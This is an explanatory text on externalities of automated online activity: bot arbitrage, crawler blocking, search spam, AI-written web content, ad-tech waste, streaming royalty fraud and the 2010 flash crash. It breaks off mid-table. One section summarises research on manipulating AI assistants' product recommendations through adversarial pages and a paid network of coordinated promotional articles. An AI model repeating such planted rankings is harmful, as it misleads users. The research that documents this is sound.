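Solmaz, Heimbach and colleagues measured such attempts in their 2025 paper *Optimistic MEV in Ethereum Layer 2s*. In the first three months of that year, the attempts accounted for more than half of the computing work on Base and Optimism but less than a quarter of the fees. On Arbitrum, they accounted for 7 percent of the computing work, so cheap transactions alone don't make the problem inevitable.

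These shares overstate the harm to other users. Bots that pay low fees may fill space nobody else wanted, and someone who pays slightly more can usually get ahead of them. Arbitrage is also useful because it brings prices on different exchanges together. But one successful trade is enough to close a price gap, and every computer that keeps the full record still has to process the failed attempts.

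### Sites that close, and what their readers lose

The usual first defence against crawlers is robots.txt, a file in which a website asks them to stay away from some or all of its pages. In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues examined the sources of a large and widely used training dataset. They found that, mostly within a year, these files had come to forbid AI use of more than 28 percent of the most important and actively maintained sources. But crawlers can ignore the file. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* cites research showing that scrapers comply less as the rules get stricter and that AI search crawlers rarely check the file. Stricter rules may therefore keep out the crawlers that follow them without stopping the ones that caused the problem.

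Sites then block suspicious traffic or require a login, which also keeps out legitimate users. COAR (2025) warns that repositories trying to keep out AI bots have also shut out the indexes and aggregators that help researchers find papers. Wikimedia has a similar difficulty, because any program can claim to be another company's bot. Each site weighs its server bill against the visitors it would lose. It has no reason to consider the student whose search tool no longer finds a paper, so restricting access also creates an externality.

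*Get In, Decide, Prove* reports that one large network now blocks bots it classifies as agents by default on pages with ads, for domains new to the network. Site owners have less freedom to refuse Google, because its main crawler serves both search and AI products, and *terms.txt* puts Google search at roughly 88 percent of referral traffic. They can much more easily turn away a small newcomer's crawler, even if it causes less load, so blocking may protect the largest companies from competition.

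Some defences do less damage. EFF, the digital-rights group, advises site owners to start with a cache, replace pages generated on request with static files, and slow down the particular bots causing trouble. These measures reduce the load on the server without making human readers prove they are human. They don't help much with a database that must compute a new answer for every query, and a scraper that spreads its requests over thousands of addresses can stay under the limits. Sites can also charge for crawling or require bots to prove their identity.

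The case for keeping sites open is strong, because automated visitors often create far more value than they cost. UKSG's *Mitigating the impact of AI bots* notes that people find material in repositories mainly through search engines, aggregators and other indexing services. Suppose a user's assistant reads 20 pages, each costing its host 0.02 cents, and saves the user ten minutes of searching. The hosts together spend 0.4 cents, and the user gains time worth $3 at the rate used for the thousand shops. A site that blocks the assistant to save its share of the 0.4 cents deprives the user of a much larger benefit.

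The hosts object that they get none of the $3. If the user would otherwise have visited all 20 pages and each visit earned a cent from advertisements, the hosts also lose 20 cents. Most of that loss is a pecuniary externality, since advertisers keep the money and can spend it elsewhere, but the advertising revenue may have paid for writing the pages. The balance also changes when a server is nearly full.

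Blocking AI crawlers may not even protect a publisher's income. *Do AI Assistants Fetch Empty Pages More?* (2026) cites a comparison by Zhao and Berman in which large news publishers that blocked AI crawlers had lower traffic than those that did not. AI services may have been sending them readers, or the publishers that blocked crawlers may already have been in decline. Publishers can see the cost of serving crawlers on their hosting bills, but they have no record of the readers they would have gained through them.

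## Search spam

Publishers compete for readers from search engines, and only a few pages can appear near the top of the results. Because search engines can't measure usefulness directly, they score pages by signs they can measure, such as links from other sites, length and the words in headings, and publishers learn to produce those signs.

### How a ranking becomes a contest

Suppose careful headphone reviews tend to be long, so a search engine starts to rank longer pages higher. Publishers notice and pad their pages. Length is then a poor sign of a careful review, so the engine switches to another sign, which publishers also study. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it.

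A publisher who avoids search spam loses readers to those who use it. Suppose ten sites share 10,000 visits a month in proportion to their search ranking scores, with shares from 8 to 12 percent, and each visit earns 10 cents. For $20 a month, a site can double its score without improving its reviews. If only one site does this, and it starts with a 10 percent share, its visits rise from 1,000 to about 1,800 and it earns an extra $82 before paying the $20. If all ten do it, each site gets the same number of visits as before and has $20 less. If the site with a 10 percent share then stops, it saves $20 but its visits fall to about 530, which reduces its revenue by $47.

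The ten sites together spend $200 a month just to keep the same ranks, much like rivals competing for a fixed prize. Readers lose too if some sites are better at optimising than at reviewing, because a site that spends its whole budget on rank can overtake one that buys and tests headphones. Fortune (2024) put search engine optimisation (SEO), the trade of raising a page's rank, at $76 billion in 2023. Some of that money paid for things readers want, such as clearer pages, so the figure is not a measure of waste.

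### A year of product reviews

In *Is Google Getting Worse?* (2024), Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues ran 7,392 searches such as "best headphones" and "best anvils" on Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, which shows Google's results. They saved the top 20 results for each search and looked for affiliate links, which earn a page's owner a commission when readers follow them or buy something. They started in August 2022 and repeated the searches about every two weeks from October until September 2023.

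For comparison, the study ran the same searches on ChatNoir, a simple research engine that nobody has much reason to optimise for, and examined a large sample of popular web pages. DuckDuckGo's results closely resembled Bing's.

| Where the pages came from | Pages with affiliate links | Pages that looked like reviews | Affiliate pages for every 100 reviews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google, through Startpage | 29% | 54% | 54 |
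| Bing | 42% | 59% | 71 |
| ChatNoir | 18% | 39% | 46 |
| Sample of web pages | 2.35% | 7% | 34 |

Much of the gap between 29 percent and 2.35 percent arises because the searches asked for reviews. The last column, calculated from the other two, roughly adjusts for this, though not every affiliate page is a review. On this measure, Google was only a little above the research engine, while Bing was well above it.

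Pages nearer the top of the search results had more affiliate links, with a correlation of −0.99 between position and the average number of links. They were also longer and more repetitive on average. Averaging over so many pages hides nearly all the differences between them, and Bevendorff and colleagues stress that links can't predict where an individual page will rank. The correlation also doesn't show that affiliate links raise a page's rank, since sites that earn commissions may have more money and more reason to optimise.

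Google made eleven substantial changes to its ranking during the study. Spam sites often vanished after a change, and the number of affiliate links on the most link-heavy pages dropped, then gradually rose until the next change. Google's results improved somewhat in this respect over the whole year, and Search Engine Roundtable questioned whether press headlines had reported the study correctly. However, vocabulary became less varied in the results of all three engines, which may mean the text was getting worse.

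The study covers searches for product reviews, where affiliates have an obvious reason to compete, but not searches for things like a bus timetable or a medical symptom. It has no data from before August 2022, so it can't show whether Google used to be better. It also includes no reader feedback on whether the results helped. An affiliate link alone is not a sign of spam, because reviewers who do test products may also live on commissions.

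### How much of the web AI writes

That study ended when language models had only begun to make pages cheaper to write. Later studies measure AI's share of all pages, of new pages, and of the pages people are shown.

Most of the following studies of AI-written web content draw on Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5.1 million pages in many languages. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, sampled English pages. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) looked for whole sites written mostly by AI, both in the archive and in Bing's search results for how-to questions. Graphite, a marketing agency, counted new articles in *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* and articles that reach users in *How Does AI-Generated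 Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?*

| Study | What it counted | AI's share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages, August 2026 | 24% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles, early 2026 | 50% |
| He and Govindan | English sites first archived in early 2026 | 21% |
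| Graphite | Articles in the first two pages of Google results, June 2025 | 14% |
| Graphite | Articles cited by ChatGPT and Perplexity, 2025 | 18% |
| He and Govindan | Sites in Bing's top 20 for how-to searches, 2025 | 14% |

AI's share of new articles has stayed near 50 percent since early 2025, but its share of all pages is still rising. This is possible because new articles are being added to a web that is mostly older text. A steady flow of new articles doesn't explain why the rise has sped up from 4.6 to 8.1 percentage points a year. Pages from shops and service firms may account for some of the acceleration, since Graphite counted only articles and lists.

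AI wrote 50 percent of new articles but only 14 percent of those in Google's results. The results include articles from before ChatGPT, so there would be a gap even if Google treated all text alike. Better evidence that Google penalises AI text is that AI had written only 7 percent of the articles in first place, but this could also be because older pages have had longer to collect links. Bing hardly seemed to distinguish between AI and human writing. Sites written mostly by AI had a median position of 12, compared with 11 for other sites, and at least one mostly AI-written site appeared in the top ten for 44 percent of searches.

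Links between sites are another rough guide to what people see. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 27.5 percent of pages on the least connected sites, which include those of hair salons and dog walkers, compared with 11.6 percent on the most connected sites.

None of these percentages measures spam, because a plumber who asks a chatbot to describe the firm's services may produce a useful page. Still, He and Govindan found a clear financial motive at 80 percent of the mostly AI-written sites in their archive sample, compared with 60 percent of the others. One group of 18 sites that share an advertising account has published more than 290,000 posts. Each site covers one narrow topic, such as eggs, and credits all its posts to a single fictitious author.

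### How detectors err

All these figures depend on software that detects statistical patterns typical of AI writing. A detector can flag human text or miss AI text, and even a low rate of false alarms matters when AI text is rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 sites are AI-written, and a detector finds them all but also flags 1 percent of the other 950. It flags about 60 sites, roughly one in six of them wrongly.

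Researchers can correct an estimate of the overall share of AI pages even when they can't tell which pages a detector has misjudged. If the detector flags a share *a* of human pages and a share *b* of AI pages, and the true share of AI pages is *p*, it flags a share *f* = *pb* + (1 − *p*)*a* of all pages, so *p* = (*f* − *a*)/(*b* − *a*). To estimate *a*, Visokay and colleagues ran detectors on pages archived before 2022, when hardly any text came from language models. They used a more elaborate version of the formula that accounts for differences in language, length and type of site.

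This correction explains little of the gap between Visokay and colleagues' results and Pew's, although both used the same detector. Pew flagged 10 percent of English pages, which the correction raises to about 13 percent, assuming a false-alarm rate of 1 percent and a detection rate of 72.5 percent, one estimate for English text. Visokay and colleagues estimate 33 percent for pages only in English. Much of the difference probably comes from what each study counts. Pew set its cut-off to match a commercial detector, whereas Visokay and colleagues apparently used a more lenient one, since they flagged 4.5 percent of older English pages. They also left out pages with little text.

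Detectors are much less accurate in some settings. The same detector caught only 36 percent of AI text in a test of other languages. He and Govindan's detector wrongly flagged a site hosting the Bible, probably because that text is so common in training data that language models predict it easily. In September 2026 they made 67 sites with a newly updated website builder, and their detector missed every one. A commercial detector caught them, but checking 100,000 sites with it would have cost over $100,000, compared with about $300 for theirs. They therefore treat their figures as minimums.

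There may also be no right answer to whether a page is AI-written if a person drafted it and a model rewrote it. UTS (2026), a commentary from the University of Technology Sydney, argues that people now work with AI in too many ways for anyone to safely estimate how much of a given text came from AI.

### Competing for an assistant's recommendation

An AI assistant that searches the web may name only two or three products, so sellers have begun to optimise for its answers too. *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2024) tested what happens when sellers try to manipulate these recommendations. It asked the assistants Bing and Perplexity to choose among four competing products and varied how many of the products' pages were designed to manipulate the choice.

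An honest seller gained by manipulating the assistants, no matter how many other sellers already did. But when all the sellers did it, assistants recommended each product less often than when none did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's best choice leaves everyone worse off. In the headphone example, the number of visits was fixed, so the sites only wasted $20 each. Here the sellers also reduced the total number of recommendations. The experiment was small, and manipulating an assistant is not an ordinary way to earn a modest profit, but the incentive is the same as in milder forms of optimisation.

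In November 2026, Tang, Wang and colleagues published evidence from real campaigns in *GEOHunter*, a study of a paid network that publishes promotional articles on three Chinese platforms for AI assistants to find. They ordered two articles about a company they had invented, then traced other accounts that promoted the same clients in a coordinated way. They examined 1,985 accounts with about 466,000 apparent promotions, mostly for ordinary goods and services. On one platform, the median account had nine followers, so few people can have been reading it directly.

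One client was a bicycle brand. The network had published 1,185 articles naming it, and many of them ranked bicycle makers as "one king and four queens", with the client as king. When the researchers asked Baidu's assistant to rank road-bike brands, it repeated this ranking in two of three attempts.

Accounts in the network wrote 4.5 percent of the pages that nine assistants cited and the researchers could retrieve. Counting every page that names a client raises the share to 20 percent, but some of those pages are genuine coverage. In a larger test on eight of the assistants, 52 percent of answers named the network's client, and 68 percent named a leading brand in the same category.

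Those figures don't show how much the articles helped the clients, because nobody knows how often assistants would have named them without the articles. Clients with more articles weren't named more often. The articles may do little, or rival campaigns may cancel one another out. The main test covered only 14 clients, so a moderate benefit could also have gone undetected. A single vendor's network published the articles, but each client is a separate firm looking for customers, and each has a reason to pay if its competitors do.

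In March 2026, a Chinese television programme exposed the use of ranked lists to influence AI assistants. On the network's main platform, such lists fell from 50 percent of promotions in December 2025 to 18 percent in September 2026, while titles written as buyers' questions became more common. Google may also be responding. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds* that Google's AI summaries now cite fewer lists in which a brand ranks itself first. Of the AI answers that did use such a list, 83 percent left out the brand that had published it.

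### Training later models on AI text

Developers train language models on text from the web, so pages published now affect later models. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports that researchers worry this could create a feedback loop of low-quality text.

The danger is greatest when AI text replaces human text. If one document in 1,000 mentions a rare bird, there is a 37 percent chance that a random sample of 1,000 documents won't mention it at all. A model trained only on that sample can't learn about the bird, and neither can a second model trained only on the first one's output. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that repeated training of this kind makes models lose rare material first and eventually produce nonsense. The same year, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that the damage stays limited if developers keep the original human text and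 add AI text to it.

Visokay and colleagues likewise note that the effect of AI text on a model depends on how much weight that text gets in training. About four fifths of the recent growth in AI text came from poorly connected sites, so a developer can avoid much of it by favouring well-connected ones, though this also loses some human writing. AI text that someone has checked can be useful for training. Unchecked promotion is a bigger worry, because a claim repeated by a hundred accounts can look like a hundred people agreeing.

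### What optimisation does for readers

Some optimisation is useful. A baker who puts "gluten-free cakes in Leeds" in a page's title helps customers find the shop, and a faster-loading site saves readers time. Bevendorff and colleagues call SEO a double-edged sword for this reason, and cite an estimate that at least 80 percent of web pages use some form of it. The headphone example assumes that the $20 buys only a higher score, so it leaves out these benefits.

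Search engines also have strong reasons to fight spam, since people who keep getting junk may switch to another engine or ask an AI assistant. A Google update in August reportedly targeted mass-produced pages (Montti, 2026, *Reports Indicate Google's Spam Update Focused On SEO AI Content*), and Google finished another in October (Schwartz, 2026, *November 2026 Google Webmaster Report*). Google now singles out mass-produced AI content, fake authors and attempts to game AI answers in its written guidance (Ray, 2026, *Prediction*). In November, a broader update reduced the visibility of some groups of pages built from templates (Taylor, 2026, *The Panda-Style Update Happened*). Such updates can also hurt honest publishers, who may have good reason to use templates, for example to make a timetable page for every bus stop.

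These efforts seem to have had some success. AI's share of the articles in Google's results was 12 percent in Graphite's *AI Content & Search*, from May 2024, and 14 percent a year later, although the two studies used different detectors. Graphite, an agency that advises companies on search, suspects that AI's share of new articles has levelled off because publishers learned that AI articles rank poorly. It didn't test that explanation, and it has an interest in the subject.

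Cheap pages, like cheap emails, can be profitable even when almost all of them fail. Suppose a page that ranks well earns $400. If a person writes it for $200, it needs a 1 in 2 chance of ranking well to break even. If a model writes it for 10 cents, it needs only a 1 in 4,000 chance, so a search engine could keep 99.9 percent of such pages from ranking well and publishing them would still be profitable.

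## Automated advertising and shared royalty pools

A page that never appears in search results can still make money if its owner buys visitors and shows them enough advertisements. Advertisers buy much of their space through automated auctions and pay per view, at a price that hardly depends on whether the page is worth reading.

### How a page sells one advertising slot

Suppose someone opens an article about camping that has an ad slot at the top. If the publisher hasn't already sold the slot directly to an advertiser, its software offers the slot to several ad exchanges, which are automated marketplaces. PPC Land's *IAB Tech Lab finally defines what a programmatic auction actually is* (2026) sets out the industry's official twelve-step account of what follows, which comes down to five steps:

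1. The exchange checks that the seller has the right to sell the slot, and may add what it knows about the reader.
2. It sends a bid request, which describes the slot and the reader, to programs that buy space for advertisers.
3. Each program works out whether the slot suits any of its campaigns, and may return a bid.
4. The exchange picks a winning bid and passes it to the publisher's ad server, which also considers offers from other exchanges.
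5. The ad appears, the advertiser pays for one impression (one showing of one ad), and the publisher receives the money minus fees.

All of this happens in the fraction of a second before the ad loads.

The third step leaves out the quality of the page. Suppose a tent maker earns $20 on each sale, and its program estimates that this reader, who looked at tents last week, has a 1 in 4,000 chance of buying one after seeing the ad. Showing the ad to this reader is then worth half a cent. The estimated chance depends mostly on the reader. The program may also check whether the ad will be visible and whether the advertiser wants to avoid the page's subject, but not whether the article is accurate or useful.

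In principle, the program could learn which pages sell tents, but sales are too rare. After 4,000 views on each page, the tent maker can expect an average of one sale from a good page and half a sale from a page half as effective, and will often get none from either. Advertisers therefore rely on things they can measure quickly. The law firm Reed Smith notes that pages built for ads often score well because the ads are visible, the visitors are human and the subjects are inoffensive, but that these pages typically do little to increase sales. News pages can score worse. AdExchanger, a trade publication, complains that advertisers avoid news for fear of what their ads might appear beside, yet spend billions on pages designed to capture their budgets.

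### Pages built to carry advertisements

Suppose a site can attract visitors for 3 cents each by advertising a list of forgotten child stars. It spreads the list over ten screens with five ads on each. If a visitor clicks through all ten and each ad earns 0.1 cents, the site takes in 5 cents and profits by 2 cents. A careful article on a single screen with five ads earns only 1 cent per visitor, even if each ad pays twice as much, so its publisher can't afford to advertise for the same visitor.

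The industry calls such sites "made for advertising". Many of their owners are mild profit-seekers, since real people see the ads and nobody has to break a rule. Ad fraud is different because programs imitate readers and advertisers pay for ads that no person sees.

As with search spam, cheap writing makes the business easier to enter. A page that a language model wrote for 10 cents breaks even after five visitors if the profit per visitor is 2 cents.

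Readers lose time on these sites, and advertisers pay for views that seldom sell anything. Other publishers get less from the same advertising budgets, though most of that loss is a transfer to others. Some of the harm falls on people outside the market. Reed Smith reports that ads on these sites produce 26 percent more carbon emissions than other ads.

### What advertisers bought in 2023 and what they buy now

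In June 2023, the Association of National Advertisers (ANA) reported that made-for-advertising sites received 21 percent of the impressions and 15 percent of the spending in a study of American advertisers, so an ad on such a site cost about a third less than one elsewhere. The study followed $123 million that 21 companies spent between September 2022 and January 2023. ANA put the worldwide market for this kind of automated advertising at $88 billion. If the 21 companies were typical, made-for-advertising sites would have collected about $13 billion a year. The average campaign ran on 44,000 websites, far more than anyone could check by hand.

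In its complete report, published in December, ANA found that only 36 cents of each dollar effectively reached a consumer. Fees took 29 cents, and another 35 cents went to ads that were fraudulent, not viewable, impossible to measure or placed on made-for-advertising sites. Publishers received about 71 cents, but nearly half of that paid for poor impressions. Adweek's *Only One-Third of Every Programmatic Dollar Reaches End-User, ANA Report Finds* (2023) adds that the price of an impression did not indicate its quality.

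Spending on these sites then fell sharply. The figures for 2025 and 2026 come from ANA (2025) and ANA's *Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2026).

| Period | Advertisers supplying data | Share of spending on made-for-advertising sites |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 2022 to January 2023 | 21 | 15% |
| July to September 2025 | 21 | 0.39% |
| October to December 2025 | 35 | 0.4% |
| January to March 2026 | 66 | 1.1% |

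By the time of the ANA's first follow-up report, advertisers had become choosier about where their ads ran. The average campaign was down to 23,000 websites and apps, according to MediaPost. The industry had also agreed on a definition of these sites, which made it easier for advertisers to tell their agencies to avoid them.

The table overstates the improvement somewhat. The 2023 study covered only the open web, while nearly half of spending in early 2026 went to streaming television and 42 percent to websites. If all the made-for-advertising pages were on websites, they took about 2.6 percent of web spending, which is still far below 15 percent. The advertisers also volunteered their data, and companies that watch their spending closely are probably better at avoiding these pages, so other advertisers may still be paying for them.

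The ANA mentions "AI slop" as a growing type of made-for-advertising content, but the rise to 1.1 percent is weak evidence of a surge in such content. The number of advertisers supplying data nearly doubled in the same quarter, so the rise may reflect less careful buying by the new advertisers.

Results for advertising as a whole have improved less. Fiducia's *ANA Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2026) reports that 45.1 percent of spending in the second quarter of 2026 bought impressions that met all of ANA's standards. Fiducia, which helps produce the benchmark, calls this a record. But ANA had announced 47.1 percent for the third quarter of 2025, so the calculation may have changed. Price remains a poor guide to quality. In the first quarter of 2026, the half of advertisers with worse results paid $7.40 per thousand impressions, while the better half paid $5.45. In the second quarter,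 the worse half paid $6.55 and the better half paid $7.90.

### The same slot, offered many times

Exchanges earn a fee on each sale, so they compete to sell each slot. An exchange can improve its chances by offering the same slot more than once. It may connect to the publisher through several pieces of software, each of which produces its own request, or resell the slot through another exchange.

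Suppose ten exchanges each send a buyer one request offering the same ad slot, and the buyer is equally likely to buy through any request. Each exchange has a 10 percent chance of making the sale. If one exchange sends three requests, it accounts for 3 of the 12, and its chance rises to 25 percent. If all ten send three, each exchange's chance returns to 10 percent, but the buyer's computers must process 30 requests instead of 10. If one exchange then goes back to sending one request, its chance falls below 4 percent.

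Buyers can't examine everything they are offered. According to AdExchanger's *Attack Of The Clones*, a buying platform might ask an exchange for 6 million requests a second, and the exchange tries to send the ones most likely to win. Processing billions of requests is expensive for both sides. Buying programs bid less when they see duplicates, to avoid overspending or showing one person the same ad too often. AdExchanger's *Conflicting Truths About Auction Duplication* points out that this reduces bids for every exchange, including those that connect to each publisher only once. Exchanges with only one connection per publisher also win less than their share of sales.

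Publishers face the same pressure. In AdExchanger's *The Bidstream Is A Duplicative, Chaotic Mess*, the industry analyst Chris Kane warns that some buying platforms receive so many resold requests that a publisher who stops allowing resale gets "totally crowded out".

Ben Hovaness, an executive at a company that buys advertising and co-chair of an industry council on the problem, estimates in AdExchanger's *The Tech Lab’s New Programmatic Governance Council* that duplication uses up about 5 cents of every dollar spent. That is more than four times the share that ANA's advertisers spent on made-for-advertising sites in early 2026. This is one executive's estimate and needs checking, but it suggests that duplication, which readers never see, may waste more money than those sites do.

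In September 2026, the council published draft rules that ask companies to send each partner only one request per slot. The rules are voluntary, according to Rijo (2026) in *IAB Tech Lab sets rules to curb duplicate ad bid requests industry-wide*. They also allow one request "per integration mechanism", so an exchange with three kinds of connection to a publisher could apparently still send three.

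Removing every duplicate might also do harm. AdExchanger's *Transaction IDs Can Reduce Auction Duplication* argues that offering a slot through several exchanges keeps them competing, and that duplicates can be useful if they are clearly labeled and differ in ways that matter, such as the data or deals attached. Rijo (2026) reports in *Unsealed ruling orders Google to open AdX and DFP to Prebid* that a court has ordered Google to connect its exchange to Prebid, software that lets publishers offer a slot to many exchanges at once. This should help other exchanges compete with Google, but it could also increase the number of requests.

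### Personal data about other people

Bid requests can also spread personal data. If an exchange sends a reader's details to 50 buying programs, at least 49 receive them without buying the slot. A private petition to the US Federal Trade Commission, *Rulemaking Petition to Issue a Regulation of Advertising Technology Companies* (2023), asked the agency to treat this sharing as unfair or deceptive unless the reader has logged in.

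A login would not protect everyone affected, because one person's data can reveal facts about others. Daron Acemoglu and colleagues argued in 2022 that people therefore share too much. Dai, Farboodi and colleagues (2026) summarise the argument in *Market Design for AI*, explaining that when people's data are correlated, someone who sells their own data harms others and has no reason to take that harm into account.

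Suppose two sisters have the same inherited illness. Each would lose $10 if advertisers found out, and a data company would gain $6 for each sister whose illness it knew about. Since $6 is less than $10, the data should stay private. But if the company pays the first sister slightly more than $10, it learns about both and gains $12. The company makes nearly $2, the first sister roughly breaks even, and the second loses $10.

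The price can also collapse. If each sister expects the other to sell, neither has any privacy left to protect, so both might sell for a cent. The company would then pay 2 cents for information whose release costs them $20.

Readers usually receive no payment for their data in ad auctions. Someone who blocks tracking can still be affected, because a program can guess their interests from people who live nearby or read the same pages. The argument doesn't establish how large the harm is. For example, if an advertiser correctly guesses that everyone on a street likes camping, the residents may lose nothing.

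### What the advertisements pay for

Despite these harms, advertising pays for a great deal of material that people can read, watch and hear for free. ANA's advertisers paid an average of $4.42 per thousand impressions in early 2026, and about 26 percent of their spending went on fees. At those rates, an article with five ads that 10,000 people read would earn its publisher about $160 after fees. People who can't afford a subscription can read it, and a small publisher can sell ad space without hiring a sales team.

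Personal data also helps pay for this. Without data showing that the reader had looked at tents, the tent maker's program might estimate the chance of a sale at 1 in 40,000 and bid a twentieth of a cent instead of half a cent. Stricter privacy could therefore reduce a publisher's income, although some advertisers might bid based on the page's subject instead.

### Music royalties as a commons

Music streaming services also pay for use without measuring quality. They pool royalty money and divide it mainly by number of plays. The law firm Venable (2026) considers this arrangement especially vulnerable to fake plays. A fixed pool is a commons because each extra play reduces the value of all the others.

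If a pool of *R* dollars covers *S* plays, each play earns *R*/*S*. If someone adds *f* plays and the pool stays the same size, each play earns *R*/(*S* + *f*), so everyone else's income falls by the fraction *f*/(*S* + *f*).

Suppose a $1 million royalty pool is divided equally among 250 million plays, so each play earns 0.4 cents. A musician with 500,000 plays earns $2,000. People then start using AI to make tracks that get 1,000 plays each.

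| New tracks | Extra plays | Income per new track | Musician's income |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,000 | $4.00 | $1,999.99 |
| 1,000 | 1 million | $3.98 | $1,992.03 |
| 25,000 | 25 million | $3.64 | $1,818.18 |
| 250,000 | 250 million | $2.00 | $1,000.00 |

The first new track costs the musician less than a cent, but 25,000 new tracks together cost $182. The table is based on people listening to the new tracks in addition to the old ones. If new tracks attracted more subscribers, the pool would grow and the musician would lose less.

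When listeners choose to play the new tracks, the money the musician loses goes to someone whose work they wanted to hear. Society loses only if the change drives away music that listeners value more, or if people spend effort on tracks whose main effect is to take plays from others. A fraudulent play, in which a program plays a song to nobody, takes the same amount from the musician but gives no listener anything.

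### What Deezer found

The French streaming service Deezer has measured both AI uploads and fraudulent plays. It received about 10,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in January 2025 and more than 50,000 by November (Music In Africa, *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer*, 2025). By April 2026 the number was almost 75,000, or 44 percent of uploads (TechCentral.ie, *Music streaming platform Deezer sees tidal wave of AI-created uploads*, 2026). In June it was almost 90,000, and AI tracks made up more than half of uploads on peak days (StereoNET, *AI music now accounts for half of Deezer uploads*, 2026). Deezer still gave a figure of nearly 90,000 in October.

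AI music tracks account for only 1 to 3 percent of plays on Deezer, which identified up to 85 percent of those plays in 2025 as fraudulent. Deezer had wondered whether AI music was becoming its own genre or appealed to younger listeners. According to Michigan Public (2025), Deezer removed the tracks from its recommended playlists to see who would still seek them out, and found that about 70 percent of the plays were fraudulent.

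Uploads alone take nothing from the pool, because a track that nobody plays earns no royalties. But a large supply of cheaply made tracks can help fraudsters hide. A million plays of one unknown song look suspicious, but they are harder to notice when spread across a thousand songs.

StereoNET's *Deezer says AI music now makes up 44% of new uploads* notes that Deezer excludes the plays it identifies as fraudulent when it calculates royalties. If 70 to 85 percent of plays of AI tracks are fraudulent, the rest make up roughly 0.15 to 0.9 percent of all plays. By the formula, they reduce other musicians' income by about the same percentage, or $3 to $18 for the musician who earns $2,000. Without the exclusion, the reduction would be 1 to 3 percent, or $20 to $60.

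Lawful AI music seems to have cost other musicians on Deezer little so far, despite the number of uploads. These figures rely on Deezer's own detection, which may miss some AI tracks and fake plays. Services that detect less fraud could be paying out much more for fake plays.

Lawful listening can also take more out of a royalty pool than the listener pays in. Suppose a subscriber who pays $12 a month plays rain sounds for eight hours every night, and the uploader has cut the recording into one-minute tracks. At 0.4 cents a play, the 480 nightly plays earn about $58 a month. Venable lists artificially short tracks among the forms of manipulation, but here the listener is real and wants to hear rain. The excess payout results from the rule for sharing the money. If the service divided each subscriber's fee only among the tracks that subscriber played, the rain sounds could never earn more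 than $12 a month from that subscriber.

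## Trading programs and flash crashes

Trading programs can react to one another in thousandths of a second, so they can do damage before anyone works out what is happening. A streaming service has more time to notice excess royalties and change its rules, because they build up over months. In a flash crash, prices fall very fast and then largely recover within minutes or hours. The best-studied example happened in the United States on the afternoon of 6 May 2010.

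### How an electronic market works

The crash began in the market for the E-mini, a futures contract whose value on a set future date depends on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' share prices. One E-mini is worth $50 times the index, or $55,000 when the index is at 1,100. Investors who own shares can sell E-minis as protection, because if prices fall, their gains on the contracts offset their losses on the shares.

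The exchange keeps an order book, which lists the offers to buy and sell that nobody has yet accepted. Prices move in ticks of a quarter of a point. In early May 2010, there were usually offers for roughly 500 contracts at the best price on each side. If buyers want 500 contracts at every tick, someone who sells 2,000 at once lowers the price by four ticks, which is one point, or 0.09 percent. If buyers want only 20 at every tick, the same sale lowers the price by 100 ticks, which is 25 points, or 2.3 percent. A market has high liquidity when people can trade a lot without moving the price much.

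Market makers supply liquidity by offering to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one. They earn the difference, called the spread, and avoid large holdings because a fall in prices could wipe out their earnings. High-frequency traders are firms whose programs trade very often and very quickly. Many of them act as market makers, but nobody in the E-mini market had a duty to keep making offers.

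### The afternoon of 6 May

The official account is a September 2010 report by the staff of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, quote its main findings. A mutual fund company wanted to protect its shares against a fall, so it started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis worth about $4.1 billion. Every minute, the program aimed to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly the sale would finish.

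| Eastern time | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 2:32 | The program starts selling in a market that is already nervous. |
| 2:32 to 2:41 | High-frequency traders, other intermediaries and longer-term investors buy the contracts. Some traders buy E-minis and sell shares, which spreads the pressure to the stock market. |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders sell about 2,000 contracts they have built up, and prices fall faster. |
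| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade more than 27,000 contracts, many with one another, but add only about 200 to their holdings. |
| 2:45:28 | Buyers' orders are down to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the morning's level. The exchange pauses trading for five seconds. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and prices soon start to recover. |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is back near its earlier price. |

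The E-mini fell 5.1 percent in the 13 minutes before the pause and rose 6.4 percent in the next 23, according to a 2014 draft by Kirilenko and colleagues. Some individual shares moved much further. Accenture, a consulting company, went from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49, and was back at $39.51 by 2:50.

WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains how a share could sell for a cent. As prices swung, safety limits in many firms' systems caused the firms to hold back from trading. That left "stub quotes", placeholder offers at absurd prices that market makers never expected anyone to accept. A program instructed to sell at the best available price accepted these offers.

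### How trading volume fed back into selling

Selling a fixed share of the trading volume is usually sensible, because a busy market tends to have more buyers, so a seller can sell more without moving the price. But volume also includes trades in which fast traders pass the same contracts among themselves.

In a simple example, other traders exchange 10,000 contracts a minute. Each contract the program sells changes hands *h* times, including the program's own sale, before a longer-term investor keeps it. The volume in any minute is 10,000 plus *h* times the program's sales in that minute, and the program sells 9 percent of that total in the next minute.

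| Times each contract changes hands | Program's sales in minute 1 | In minute 5 | In minute 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
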